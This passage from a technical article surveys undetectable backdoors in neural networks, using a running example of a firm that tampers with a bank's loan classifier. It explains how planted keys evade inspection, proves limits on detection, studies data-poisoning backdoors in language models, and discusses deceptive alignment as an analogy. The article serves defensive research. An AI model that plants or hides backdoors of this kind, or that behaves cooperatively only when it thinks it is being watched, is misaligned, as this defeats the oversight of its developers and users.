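High strength doesn't make the key very useful to a criminal. Adding $z$ to a photograph changes every pixel value by one, which nobody would see. Adding a large multiple of $z$ covers the photograph in static but barely changes the photograph's embedding. The static always has the same random pattern, so Snoogle can't use it to make a photograph of a boot collide with one of a coat. Bogdanov and colleagues mention false positives and false negatives in sensitive systems only in general terms, and leave stronger kinds of control as an open question.

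Their other proposed use, proving who trained a network, is more convincing. The trainer reveals $z$, and anyone can run the network on $z$ and on a list of zeros to check that the outputs nearly match. Nobody else could have found such a $z$ efficiently. Once revealed, $z$ can't serve as proof again, but the trainer could instead give a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that the trainer knows $z$ without disclosing it.

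### Planting the key

Finding a good $z$ for a given matrix is hard, so Snoogle chooses $z$ first and builds the matrix around it:

1. Pick each of the $n$ signs in $z$ at random.
2. For each row of the matrix, draw a target $b$ from a Gaussian with variance $n$, restricted to the range from $-\kappa\sqrt n$ to $\kappa\sqrt n$. The number $\kappa$ sets how small the products with $z$ will be.
3. Draw an ordinary Gaussian row $g$ and shift it so that its product with $z$ is exactly $b$:

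$$a=g-\frac{\langle g,z\rangle-b}{n}\,z$$

For example, let $n=4$, $z=(1,-1,1,1)$ and $b=0$, and let the Gaussian row be $g=(1.2,\,-0.3,\,0.5,\,-0.4)$. Its product with $z$ is 1.6, so Snoogle subtracts $0.4z$ and gets $a=(0.8,\,0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.8)$. The inputs $(3,5,2,7)$ and $(3,5,2,7)+z=(4,4,3,8)$ both give $-2.5$.

The shift shrinks as the input gets longer. For an input of 784 numbers, a typical weight moves by about 0.02 to 0.04 when the weights have variance 1. Snoogle then trains the rest of the network honestly.

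### Why the weights still look Gaussian

Small shifts could still add up to a visible pattern. Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign vectors that $A$ shrinks as much as it shrinks $z$. The sampler can produce $A$ from any of these vectors, so it produces matrices with many of them more often than honest sampling does. It multiplies the honest probability density of $A$ by $N(A)/\mathbb E[N]$, where $\mathbb E$ is the average over honest matrices.

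Suppose half of all honest matrices had 90 such vectors and the other half had 110. The sampler would produce the two kinds 45% and 55% of the time instead of equally often, so the total variation distance would be 0.05. If every matrix had the same number, the distance would be zero. In general,

$$d_{TV}=\frac12\,\mathbb E\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}-1\right|\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}-1}$$

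It remains to show that $N$ varies little. $\mathbb E[N^2]$ counts pairs of sign vectors that the same matrix shrinks. If the two events were independent for every pair, the ratio under the root would be 1. For two sign vectors at an angle with cosine $\rho$, one row shrinks both with a probability at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times what independence would give. Over $m$ rows the factor is at most

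$$(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}\approx 1+\frac{m\rho^2}{2}$$

when $\rho$ is small. Two random sign vectors are nearly perpendicular, and the average of $\rho^2$ is $1/n$. The ratio therefore exceeds 1 by about $m/2n$, and the distance is of order $\sqrt{m/n}$. Pairs of nearly identical vectors are strongly correlated but very rare. Bounding their effect adds a logarithmic factor.

This works only if $\kappa$ is not much smaller than $2^{-n/m}$. Each row keeps a fraction of roughly $\kappa$ of the $2^n$ sign vectors, so at $\kappa=2^{-n/m}$ about one vector is left after $m$ rows. If Snoogle makes $\kappa$ much smaller, honest matrices almost never have such a vector, while every backdoored matrix does.

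### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the later layers use leaky ReLU units that multiply negative totals by $t$, and no later weight matrix stretches one vector more than $r$ times as much as another of the same length. For a network of depth $d$, where $m$ grows like a power of $n$ but more slowly than $n$ itself, Bogdanov and colleagues prove

$$d_{TV}=\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac mn}\right),\qquad \text{strength}\ge\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{t^{\,d}\;2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;r^{\,d-1}}\right)$$

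The tildes hide slowly growing factors.

With a million inputs, a first layer that reduces them to 1,000 numbers, and 31 layers with $t=0.01$ and $r$ close to 1, the strength is around $10^{234}$ and $\sqrt{m/n}$ is about 0.03, ignoring constants and the hidden factors. Each layer divides the guaranteed strength by 100, but $2^{1000}$ is so large that the strength stays high.

The distance is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an examiner can achieve nearly all of the possible advantage simply by adding up the squares of all the first-layer weights. Each row's squares add up to $n$ on average in an honest matrix, but to about $n-1$ in a backdoored one, because Snoogle has fixed the row's component along $z$ close to zero. In the example with a million inputs, this test has an advantage of slightly under 1%.

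To make the advantage small, the first layer has to compress a lot. For the photograph with 150,528 numbers, reducing $\sqrt{m/n}$ to 1% would leave only 15 numbers after the first layer, probably too few for most practical tasks.

### Why outsiders cannot find collisions

An outsider who finds a colliding pair can subtract one input from the other to get a list of small whole numbers $x$ for which $Ax$ is close to zero. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, prove that anyone who can do this for random matrices can also find short vectors in any lattice. Leaving out technical details, the argument goes like this:

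1. Take any lattice in $m$ dimensions, described by a matrix $B$ whose columns generate it. Its cells, copies of one slanted box, fill the whole space.
2. Draw $n$ Gaussian vectors, spread widely enough that each lands almost uniformly within whatever cell it falls into. Write these vectors as the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Describe each vector's position within its cell by $m$ fractions. The fractions form an $m$-by-$n$ matrix $A$ that looks random, whatever the lattice was.
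4. Give $A$ to the collision finder, which returns small whole numbers $x$ with $Ax=e$, where $e$ is tiny.
5. Compute $Ux-Be$. This is a lattice vector, because the columns of $U$ and $BA$ differ only by lattice vectors. It is short, because $x$ and $e$ are small.

Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors. The argument applies to random matrices, but an outsider attacking Snoogle's network has a backdoored matrix. Bogdanov and colleagues relate the two cases using Rényi divergence, a stricter measure of closeness than total variation distance. If an outsider succeeds on 10% of backdoored networks, the same method must succeed on about 1% or more of honest ones, which is enough to contradict the assumption. In the version published at ICML 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues identify the assumption as learning with errors, which none of this year's lattice attacks has broken.

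The proof leaves a gap between the values of $\kappa$ that efficient algorithms are known to reach and those it shows are out of their reach. For keys made of signs, Bogdanov and colleagues showed in 2025 that efficient algorithms can reach a $\kappa$ of about $\sqrt{m/n}$ but, under the lattice assumption, cannot reach values well below $1/\sqrt n$. These bounds are 0.03 and 0.001 in the million-input example. The gap hardly matters because the planted key reaches $2^{-1000}$, far below both.

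### Honest networks have the same collisions

Since $N(A)$ stays close to its average, nearly every honest matrix also has, by chance, sign vectors that work as well as a planted key. For a layer that reduces 100 numbers to 10, about 100 of the $10^{30}$ sign vectors shrink all ten outputs to less than 1/512 of their standard deviation. Under the lattice assumption, no efficient method can find such vectors once the network is large enough and compresses strongly enough.

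This limit on reverse-engineering therefore doesn't depend on tampering. Even if the bank supplied the random numbers and watched every step of the training, its network would have strong collisions that the bank couldn't find. Tampering only lets Snoogle know one of them.

The bank can still predict the network's outputs on ordinary images, because the backdoor changes average accuracy by at most the total variation distance. It can also describe the mechanism completely, since the first layer multiplies by $A$ and the key works because $Az$ is tiny. Developers train the later layers in the usual way, and the theorem does not rule out working out what those layers have learned.

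The theorem rules out finding the trigger, but only for efficient examiners. Whether the bank can detect a hidden behaviour depends on what it is asking. Strong collisions almost certainly exist, and the bank can conclude this without looking at the weights. But even unlimited computing time gives it an advantage of only about $\sqrt{m/n}$ in determining whether somebody planted one and holds the key. The weights of a backdoored network could equally well have come from an honest trainer, so most of the evidence is in Snoogle's records.

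### The Fashion-MNIST demonstration

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the construction on Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. The first layer reduces each picture's 784 pixels to 256 numbers. During training, a penalty kept the later weight matrices close to distance-preserving. A linear classifier that used the network's embeddings correctly classified about 89% of test pictures, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The three requirements therefore still allow a network to learn something useful.

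They first made the pictures greyer so that no pixel would go out of range, then added a multiple of $z$ large enough to make the change visible. This reduced accuracy to about 86.5%. In their example, the change covered a picture of an ankle boot in static, but the embedding was still much closer to the original picture's than the embedding of another ankle boot picture was.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing at this size. The compression ratio is $784/256\approx3.06$, so $2^{n/m}$ is about 8.4, while $\sqrt{nm}$ is 448. The guaranteed strength is therefore about 0.02, far below 1, even before the later layers reduce it. The bound on the distance is about 0.57 before its unknown constant and logarithmic factor, so it might not exclude a perfect detector. Summing the squared weights gives an advantage of about 16%. Pooled over 100 such networks, each with its own key, the same test would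 be right about 98% of the time.

The hardness result doesn't cover this case either, because the key needs a $\kappa$ of at least about 0.12 to stay statistically hidden, and the lattice argument applies only below about 0.036. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan's proof requires the number of columns to exceed a power of the number of rows, and they leave open the case where the two are proportional. The planted key probably still achieves a smaller $\kappa$ than the best known algorithms, which reach roughly 0.57, but only by a small factor, and there is no proof that better algorithms don't exist.

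Bogdanov and colleagues say that, depending on the parameters, they can make colliding embeddings orders of magnitude closer than those of other pictures in the same category, but they leave the exact distance for particular parameters to future work. If Snoogle set $\kappa$ to 0.01, however, the expected number of equally good sign vectors in an honest matrix would be about $2^{-1000}$, so an examiner with unlimited time could identify the backdoor with near certainty.

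### The search for planted collisions

In a separate experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues planted a key in single layers with 100 inputs and compared it with the best collisions that three algorithms could find. The simplest algorithm changes the one input number with the smallest effect. The online algorithm goes through the inputs in order and picks each entry to keep the running total small. Kernel rounding solves $Ax=0$ in real numbers and rounds the solution to signs. The last two come from the 2025 work, and the table shows their best result from 100 runs. All values are lengths of $Az$, so smaller is better.

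| Outputs $m$ | Planted key | One input changed | Online algorithm | Kernel rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $2.6\times10^{-10}$ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | $3.3\times10^{-10}$ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted key does 200 to 400 million times better than the best algorithm, but all three rows lie outside the range where the proof of statistical closeness applies. With 10 outputs, statistical closeness requires a $\kappa$ of about $10^{-3}$ or more, and the chance that an honest matrix has any sign vector as good as the planted one is below $10^{-60}$. That chance is even smaller with more outputs. The planted key's large advantage comes from giving up the guarantee that the backdoor is statistically hidden, so the theorem can't account for it.

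Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that such backdoors may still be hidden from efficient examiners. That is possible, but the evidence is weak. They report that the rows of a backdoored matrix passed a standard test for normality, which measures only the shape of the distribution. The key in these experiments was all $+1$s, so the 100 weights for each output added up to almost exactly zero, and the test still did not detect the backdoor. Adding up the squares of the weights would have given an advantage of about 15% in detecting it with 30 outputs.

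The three algorithms also don't include the most obvious attack. When $\kappa$ is very small, the key corresponds to an unusually short vector in a lattice, and the LLL algorithm, published in 1982, is designed to find such vectors. With up to 50 inputs and a compression ratio of 10/3, LLL failed to find the key as long as $\kappa$ was at least $10^{-m/3}$. Bogdanov and colleagues expect rounding errors to defeat it beyond 50 inputs. Those errors occur in software that works with a fixed number of digits, but LLL can also use exact arithmetic, and researchers routinely run stronger lattice algorithms in 100 dimensions. Until someone tries these, the table gives little reason to think that a key of this size is safe.

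### Layers with yes-or-no outputs

The lattice argument applies when the first layer passes on its weighted sums with little distortion. Many simple networks instead reduce each sum to a yes or no, and how hard it is to find collisions depends on how they do this. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies random layers with inputs made up of $+1$s and $-1$s, where two inputs collide if all their outputs are identical.

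If each unit outputs only the sign of its total, an algorithm can easily find collisions when the layer has few enough outputs relative to its inputs. The algorithm builds two input vectors together, giving them opposite signs on an initial block, so they differ substantially, and the same signs after that. It chooses each later sign to raise the totals that are still too low. Eventually every total is positive for both vectors, so all the outputs agree. Other methods appear to work for any layer with fewer outputs than inputs, but they lack a full proof.

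Pushing all the totals upwards no longer helps if each unit switches between yes and no at many random thresholds. For such units, Benedetti and colleagues prove an *overlap gap*, meaning that in certain groups of colliding pairs, any two pairs can be very similar or very different, but the pairs can't all be moderately similar to each other. An online algorithm, which must fix each input number before seeing the weights for the later ones, therefore has an exponentially small chance of finding two substantially different inputs that collide. They conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find such inputs when the ratio of outputs to inputs is high enough, but their proof doesn't cover lattice methods or other algorithms that look at the whole matrix at once.

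The earlier paper *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) swaps the roles of data and weights. The matrix contains the data, and a collision is two different sets of weights that give every data point the same label. The units switch between yes and no at regular intervals. In one setting, calculations predict an overlap gap once there are about 0.9 data points per weight, but the best attack tested stopped working at about 0.15. Between those values, the paper has neither a working attack nor an overlap gap to explain why the problem should be hard.

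An overlap gap is also weaker evidence of hardness than a lattice-based proof. Benedetti and colleagues note that systems of linear equations can have solutions that are just as disconnected, yet Gaussian elimination solves them quickly. These functions appeal to cryptographers because their hardness, if real, may not depend on lattices.

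## Detecting the trigger at run time

So far the bank has had to judge the classifier before using it, without a specific application to examine. Once the classifier is running, the bank has the easier task of deciding whether to trust its decision on a particular application. Christiano and colleagues study whether a defender who has all the weights can do this. A reliable method would protect the bank whenever Snoogle has only one chance to tamper, because the bank could overrule any decision it flagged.

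### The game

Let $\mathcal F$ be a class of functions that take $n$ bits and output 0 or 1, such as all loan classifiers of a certain design. The game has five steps:

1. Snoogle, who knows the bank's detection method, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal F$.
2. A random draw from $D$ picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. Snoogle sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal F$.
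4. A coin toss decides whether the bank receives $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$.
5. The bank accepts or rejects what it received.

The backdoored function must differ from the original on the trigger and almost nowhere else:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[f^*(x)\neq f(x)]\le\varepsilon,\qquad f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*)$$

The bank wins if it accepts the honest pair or rejects the backdoored one. It also wins if Snoogle's $f^*$ breaks the rule. The bank has the full description of the function it received and can draw random inputs from $D$, but it can label them only with that same function. The class is *$\varepsilon$-defendable* with confidence $1-\delta$ if some detection method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever Snoogle does, compared with one half for guessing.

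In the loan example, a customer brings Snoogle an ordinary application, and Snoogle must deliver a classifier that gives that application the opposite decision from the honest classifier. With a signature backdoor, the key holder can also edit any later application into a trigger, which the game does not model.

### Why the trigger must be random

If Snoogle could choose the trigger, it would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input on which they differ. Either function could be the original, so the bank would have no basis for deciding whether that input is a trigger.

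A random trigger doesn't help if Snoogle sees it before choosing $f$. Christiano and colleagues show this with *indicator functions*, each of which outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. With $n=20$, there are about a million inputs. Snoogle sees $x^*$ and chooses the function that outputs 1 on $x^*$ as its original. Its backdoored function outputs 1 on another random input instead, so the two functions differ on only two inputs. Snoogle has removed a backdoor from $f$ instead of inserting one. Whichever pair the bank receives, it sees a function that outputs 1 on a random input, along with an unrelated random input, so no method can beat a coin toss.

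In the actual game, Snoogle must commit to $f$ before the draw. The trigger $x^*$ is then almost certainly a point where $f$ outputs 0, and the only indicator function that outputs 1 there is the one for $x^*$. The bank can therefore reject whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it receives. This test errs only if a random input is the special point, which has about a one-in-a-million chance.

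### VC dimension and the best possible defence

If the bank has unlimited computing time, its chances depend on the class's *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*, which measures how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some function in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

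Rules of the form "refuse anyone whose debts exceed $t$" have VC dimension 1, because $t$ can be chosen to give any single applicant either decision, but no choice refuses the less indebted of two applicants and approves the other. The indicator functions also have VC dimension 1, since none of them outputs 1 on two inputs. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the work was done.

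For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Their proof shows that some method wins with probability at least $1-15d\varepsilon$ and that none can guarantee more than $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$.

The upper limit comes from an attack on a shattered set of $d$ inputs. Snoogle gives $d-1$ of them probability $\varepsilon$ each and puts the remaining probability on the last one. It labels the rare inputs at random, then flips the trigger's label if the trigger is one of them. Because the class shatters the set, it also contains the flipped function. The labels are still random after the flip, so the bank can only guess whether a rare input is the trigger.

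### Learning and voting

The defence that achieves the lower limit tries to predict what the original function $f$ would have output on the input the bank received. If the bank could do this, it would compare the prediction with the output of the function it holds. The two differ for a backdoored pair but not for an honest one.

To make the prediction, the bank labels a random sample of inputs with the function it holds, learns a new function from the sample, and applies the new function to the suspicious input. The sample has to be large enough to learn from but small enough that it probably contains no input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. Some samples will still contain one, so the bank repeats the process with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

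Suppose $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. The proof uses samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon)=20{,}000$ inputs, and each sample has at most a 20% chance of containing an input on which the functions differ. A learning method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994 makes a wrong prediction with probability at most $d/20{,}000$, or 0.05%. The majority is therefore wrong on an honest pair at most 0.1% of the time. On a backdoored pair it is wrong at most 0.2% of the time, plus the chance that a quarter or more of the samples are contaminated. With 2,000 votes, that chance is below 0.005%. Overall, the bank is guaranteed to win about 99.85% of the time, and no method could guarantee more than 99.9955%. If $\varepsilon$ were 1%, the samples could contain only about 20 inputs and the guarantee would be no better than guessing.

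These figures make the defence look better than it would be in practice, because half the pairs in the game are backdoored. If one application in a million were a trigger, a defence with a false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag a thousand honest customers for every trigger it caught.

A second method avoids learning from scratch. Write $|h-f'|$ for the probability that $h$ differs from $f'$, the function the bank holds, on a random input. The bank draws one function $h$ with probability

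$$Q_{f'}(h)\;\propto\;P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f'|}$$

and rejects if $h$ and $f'$ disagree on the input it received. $P$ is a starting distribution over the class, and a larger $m$ keeps the draw closer to $f'$. Replacing $f$ with $f^*$ changes every distance by at most $\varepsilon$, so it changes every probability by a factor of at most $e^{2m\varepsilon}$. With $m=1/\varepsilon$ the factor is about 7.4. Snoogle fixed $f$ before the trigger was known, so functions drawn from around $f$ are seldom wrong on the trigger, and functions drawn from around $f^*$ are wrong at most 7.4 times as often.

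The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but Christiano and colleagues consider the method more promising for real models. It needs only one draw, and adding Gaussian noise to the weights might approximate that draw with little compute.

### Whatever can be learned can be defended

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's method takes exponential time, but an efficient bank requires an efficient learner. Valiant gave the standard definition of efficient learning in 1984. A class is efficiently *PAC learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if one algorithm works for every distribution and every function in the class. Given random labelled examples, the algorithm must produce, with probability at least $1-\tilde\delta$, a hypothesis that is wrong on at most a fraction $\tilde\varepsilon$ of inputs. It must run in time polynomial in $n$, $1/\tilde\varepsilon$ and $1/\tilde\delta$.

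With such a learner in place of the slow one, the same voting scheme runs in polynomial time, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below some inverse polynomial. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable. The proof uses 922 votes for a confidence of 99%.

The proof applies the learner's guarantee only to the original function, so $f^*$ can be as complicated as Snoogle likes. The bank may therefore find it easy to catch the trigger in the obfuscated loan program described earlier when someone uses it, even though no efficient examiner could tell that program from the clean one by inspecting the weights. Suppose the bank can learn the honest decisions from examples, and the secret number was chosen at random. The samples the bank labels will almost certainly not include that number, so the functions it learns will treat an application containing it like any other. If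 they refuse the application and Snoogle's program approves it, the bank has caught the trigger.

The converse fails, at least in an idealised model where every program can consult a shared table of random bits. If each function in a class reads its outputs from its own part of the table, any two functions differ on about half of all inputs. There is then no $f^*$ close to $f$ for Snoogle to choose, so the bank wins by always accepting. But no efficient algorithm can learn a random table from examples.

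The bank wins in that case only because there is no backdoor to catch. Christiano and colleagues therefore let each function also override its output on one input, which is specified in its description. Snoogle can now insert a backdoor, and the bank can catch it by checking whether the input it received is the one with the override. Learning is still impossible, so the bank has to read the description to win. They conjecture that the same holds without the random table if one-way functions exist.

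### Circuits that no efficient defender can protect

For circuits of polynomial size, a bank with unlimited computing power would win almost every time, because their VC dimension is polynomial in $n$ while Snoogle needs to change only a single output, so $\varepsilon$ can be as small as $2^{-n}$. But if iO and one-way functions exist, no efficient bank can do noticeably better than guessing.

The proof uses a *pseudorandom function*, whose outputs look random to any efficient algorithm that doesn't have its secret key $K$. If the function is *puncturable*, the key holder can prepare a reduced key for a chosen input $x^*$. The reduced key gives the right output everywhere except at $x^*$, where the true output still looks random to anyone who has only the reduced key.

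A pseudorandom generator $G$ that doubles the length of its input is enough to build a puncturable pseudorandom function. The key $K$ sits at the top of a binary tree, and $G$ expands the string at each node into two halves, one for each branch, for $n$ levels. The bits of an input select a path down the tree, and the string at the end determines the function's output. To puncture a three-level tree at 010, the key holder hands over the strings at positions 1, 00 and 011, which lie just off the path. These generate four, two and one of the outputs respectively, covering every input except 010.

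Let $C_K$ be a circuit for such a function with one output bit. Snoogle picks $K$ at random and uses $f=iO(C_K)$ as the original. After the draw, it builds a circuit that contains the key punctured at $x^*$ in place of $K$, with the wrong answer $1-C_K(x^*)$ hardcoded for $x^*$. Obfuscating this circuit gives $f^*$.

The proof turns the honest pair into the backdoored pair in three steps, and an efficient bank cannot detect any of them. It uses an intermediate program $\tilde f$, which is built like $f^*$ but has the correct answer hard-coded.

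1. **From $(f,x)$ to $(f,x^*)$.** Snoogle chose $f$ before the draw, so $x^*$ is just another random input, and the two pairs have exactly the same distribution.
2. **From $(f,x^*)$ to $(\tilde f,x^*)$.** The two circuits behave identically on every input. If Snoogle pads them to the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable, even to someone who knows $x^*$.
3. **From $(\tilde f,x^*)$ to $(f^*,x^*)$.** Only the written-in bit changes. A bank that noticed could be used to predict $C_K(x^*)$ from the punctured key: write in a guess, obfuscate the circuit and see how the bank responds. Puncturing rules that out.

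The bank has the whole program and the trigger itself, and it still can't tell that anything is wrong.

The original program in this proof is useless as a classifier because its outputs look random. The theorem does require a function that is hard to learn, because if the bank could efficiently learn the original function from examples, it could detect the trigger by learning and voting. The theorem may therefore not cover a loan classifier that imitates past decisions, since such a classifier may be easy to learn.

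### Reading the depth of a decision tree

For classes of program between the learnable ones and general circuits, a program's structure can allow a faster defence than learning. A decision tree applies one yes-or-no test at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf with the final decision. Christiano and colleagues prove that, for uniformly random inputs and trees of polynomial size, the bank only has to check the depth of the leaf the input reaches.

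A tree needs many questions to single out a few inputs, because a leaf that comes after $k$ different questions receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all inputs. So to change the decision on the trigger and almost nowhere else, Snoogle has to put the trigger in a very deep leaf.

Suppose trees have at most 1,000 leaves, $\varepsilon$ is below $10^{-10}$ and the bank wants 99% confidence. The bank then rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 17 or more. In an honest tree, these leaves together receive less than $1000\times2^{-17}$, or 0.8%, of random inputs, so false alarms are rare.

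For the same reason, the trigger's leaf in the original tree is almost always at depth 16 or less. Let $k$ be the depth of its leaf in the backdoored tree. The inputs that share both leaves with the trigger make up at least $2^{-(16+k)}$ of all inputs, and the two trees disagree on every one of them. This fraction can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so $k$ must be at least 18, and the bank rejects.

The check takes no longer than running the tree once. A bank could also defend a tree by learning it, since the bank can run the tree on any inputs it likes and efficient algorithms can learn trees that way, but these algorithms need many more evaluations. Christiano and colleagues call a defence *mechanistic* if it uses how a function computes its output on the given input instead of running the function on other inputs. They suspect that similar checks exist for other functions that are constant over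 large regions. However, the proof for trees relies on uniform inputs, and the answers on real loan applications are neither balanced nor independent.

### A formula that looks normal at every gate

The obvious equivalent for a logical formula is to watch each gate and raise an alarm if its inputs form a combination that would be rare on random data. Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this check. Write $ab$ for "$a$ and $b$", and $\vee$ for "or". With four variables, the original and backdoored formulas are

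$$f=x_4x_3,\qquad f^*=\big((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3$$

Expanding $f^*$ gives $x_1x_2x_3\vee x_4x_3$, so $f^*$ differs from $f$ only when $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are all 1 and $x_4$ is 0.

In the nested version, no gate does anything unusual on the trigger, so an examiner who had recorded each gate's normal behaviour would find nothing odd. At each stage, the running result can be 1 either because the earlier variables were all 1 or because $x_4$ is 1, and the second case is common. The pattern extends to any number of variables, and every gate still receives every combination of inputs with probability at least $1/8$.

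The multiplied-out version reveals the backdoor. With 41 variables, it contains a part that outputs 1 on only one input in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite a formula before checking it. But unless P = NP, no efficient method can convert all equivalent formulas into one standard form, for the same reason that no ideal decompiler for circuits can exist. The defender would therefore have to use a more limited kind of rewriting.

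Their main open question is whether an efficient defence exists for all polynomial-size formulas. These formulas compute the same functions as polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth. Kearns and Valiant showed that this class is not efficiently PAC learnable if it is hard to find cube roots modulo a product of two secret primes, so under that assumption learning and voting can't cover all of it. The impossibility proof for general circuits doesn't settle the question either, because iO may turn a shallow circuit into a deep one.

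The question still appears to be open. A network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers can be rewritten as a circuit of logarithmic depth, so a defence for all such circuits would also cover all these networks, though only against random triggers.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Christiano and colleagues designed the game to study *deceptive alignment*, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only while it sees signs that it is in training. In the analogy, $D$ is the training data, $f$ is a cooperative model, $f^*$ is a deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input that makes $f^*$ stop cooperating. The training process takes Snoogle's place, since no outsider plants anything.

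ARC argues that if the two models differed on much more than $1/d$ of the training inputs, the differences would come up often enough during training to be removed. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Any differences that remain after training should then be rare enough for the bank's defence to work, given unlimited computation.

However, a difference rare enough to be missed in training can still be too common for the proven guarantee to be useful. With a VC dimension of a billion and a billion training examples, a difference on one input in ten billion would probably never come up in training, but at that rate the guarantee is no better than guessing.

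ARC's more serious reason for doubt is that training does not pick the trigger at random. Learning and voting works because fresh samples are unlikely to include a random trigger, but a deceptive model's trigger would depend on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. Learning a new model would also repeat the process that produced the deception. ARC worries that other ways of favouring "normal" functions might favour deception too, if deception comes from general strategies that are simple to represent.

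A mechanistic defence might transfer better. If a model contains a mechanism for recognising that it is no longer in training, a defender might notice that the mechanism is active on the present input but not on most others. Decision trees are the main natural example of such a defence so far, and Read's formula shows how easily a simple version can fail.

The impossibility result applies only loosely to trained networks. ARC thinks training is unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network is "punctured and obfuscated" in an informal sense.

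A bank that knew the unpunctured key $K$ could avoid the impossibility result by computing $C_K$ on the input it received and comparing the result with the program's output. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, concludes from this that defenders should examine how a model was produced as well as the finished model. ARC proposes variants of the game along these lines, including one where the defender sees the attacker's computation and one where the original function has to be learned from a dataset that the attacker can partly alter.

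### Backdoors planted through training data

An attacker who can only tamper with a dataset is limited in what kind of trigger they can install. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. The attacker has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and uses the labels to train the model to misbehave on those inputs. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore can't use labels to install a rule that is hard to learn, such as a signature check, and has to write it into the weights some other way.

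Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1023. The rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the products, and counted the input as a trigger if the remainder after division by 1024 was at least 512. In the easy version only one weight was non-zero, so the rule depended on the number in one secret position. In the hard version all the weights were random. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models with 10,000 training triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

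| Secret weights | Attacker, training inputs | Attacker, new inputs | Defender, new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94% | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All positions | 82–87% | 50–51% | 48–51% |

In the hard version, the models largely memorised their training examples but did not generalise to new ones, so the attacker had no working backdoor even though the secret weights stayed hidden.

The weakness of the result is that it assumes the defender has labelled triggers. If the rule is a single password, every labelled trigger contains it, so the defender already has what the attacker wanted to hide. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide labelled triggers, and tests one way to obtain them. In this experiment, a model misbehaved only if a prompt contained all of $k$ secret strings. The defender generated inputs with Piccolo, an existing tool that searches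 a model for likely triggers, and labelled them by watching what the model did.

For one or two strings, this took no more examples than learning from correct labels. For three to eight strings, it took about three times as many, and for ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. Finding the triggers became the bottleneck well before learning the rule did.

### More computation after the input arrives

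A run-time defender can also do extra computation on each input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study how much this helps in a related setting, where the attacker looks for inputs that fool a model with no backdoor. Both kinds of defender publish a model, but one must keep its model and answers fixed, while the other can do more computation once the attacker's inputs arrive.

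Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task on which the second kind of defender is strictly better. With a training budget of about $S$ and roughly $\sqrt S$ of extra computation per batch of inputs, this defender withstands attackers with a budget of about $S$. Considerably weaker attackers can defeat every fixed model that a defender could train on the same budget. Gluch and colleagues built the task for the proof, and unlike a loan decision, it has many valid answers per question, so the result doesn't show how much the bank would benefit from extra computation.

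Little is known about which ordinary tasks allow a defence of this kind. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, lists as an open question what mathematical structure a task needs before a defender can neutralise a backdoor.

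## Removing a backdoor without finding it

The bank wants sound loan decisions, and it can get them without knowing whether Snoogle planted a backdoor. Some treatments can remove a backdoor without anyone checking for one first, just as you can wash germs off your hands without testing for them. A proof that nobody can detect a backdoor doesn't rule out these treatments.

### Averaging over noisy copies

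The 2022 paper that introduced undetectable backdoors also contains a defence. Goldwasser and colleagues consider a network $h$ that gives each input a score between $-1$ and $1$. The bank adds random noise to the input many times and averages the scores:

$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb E_t\,[h(x+t)]$$

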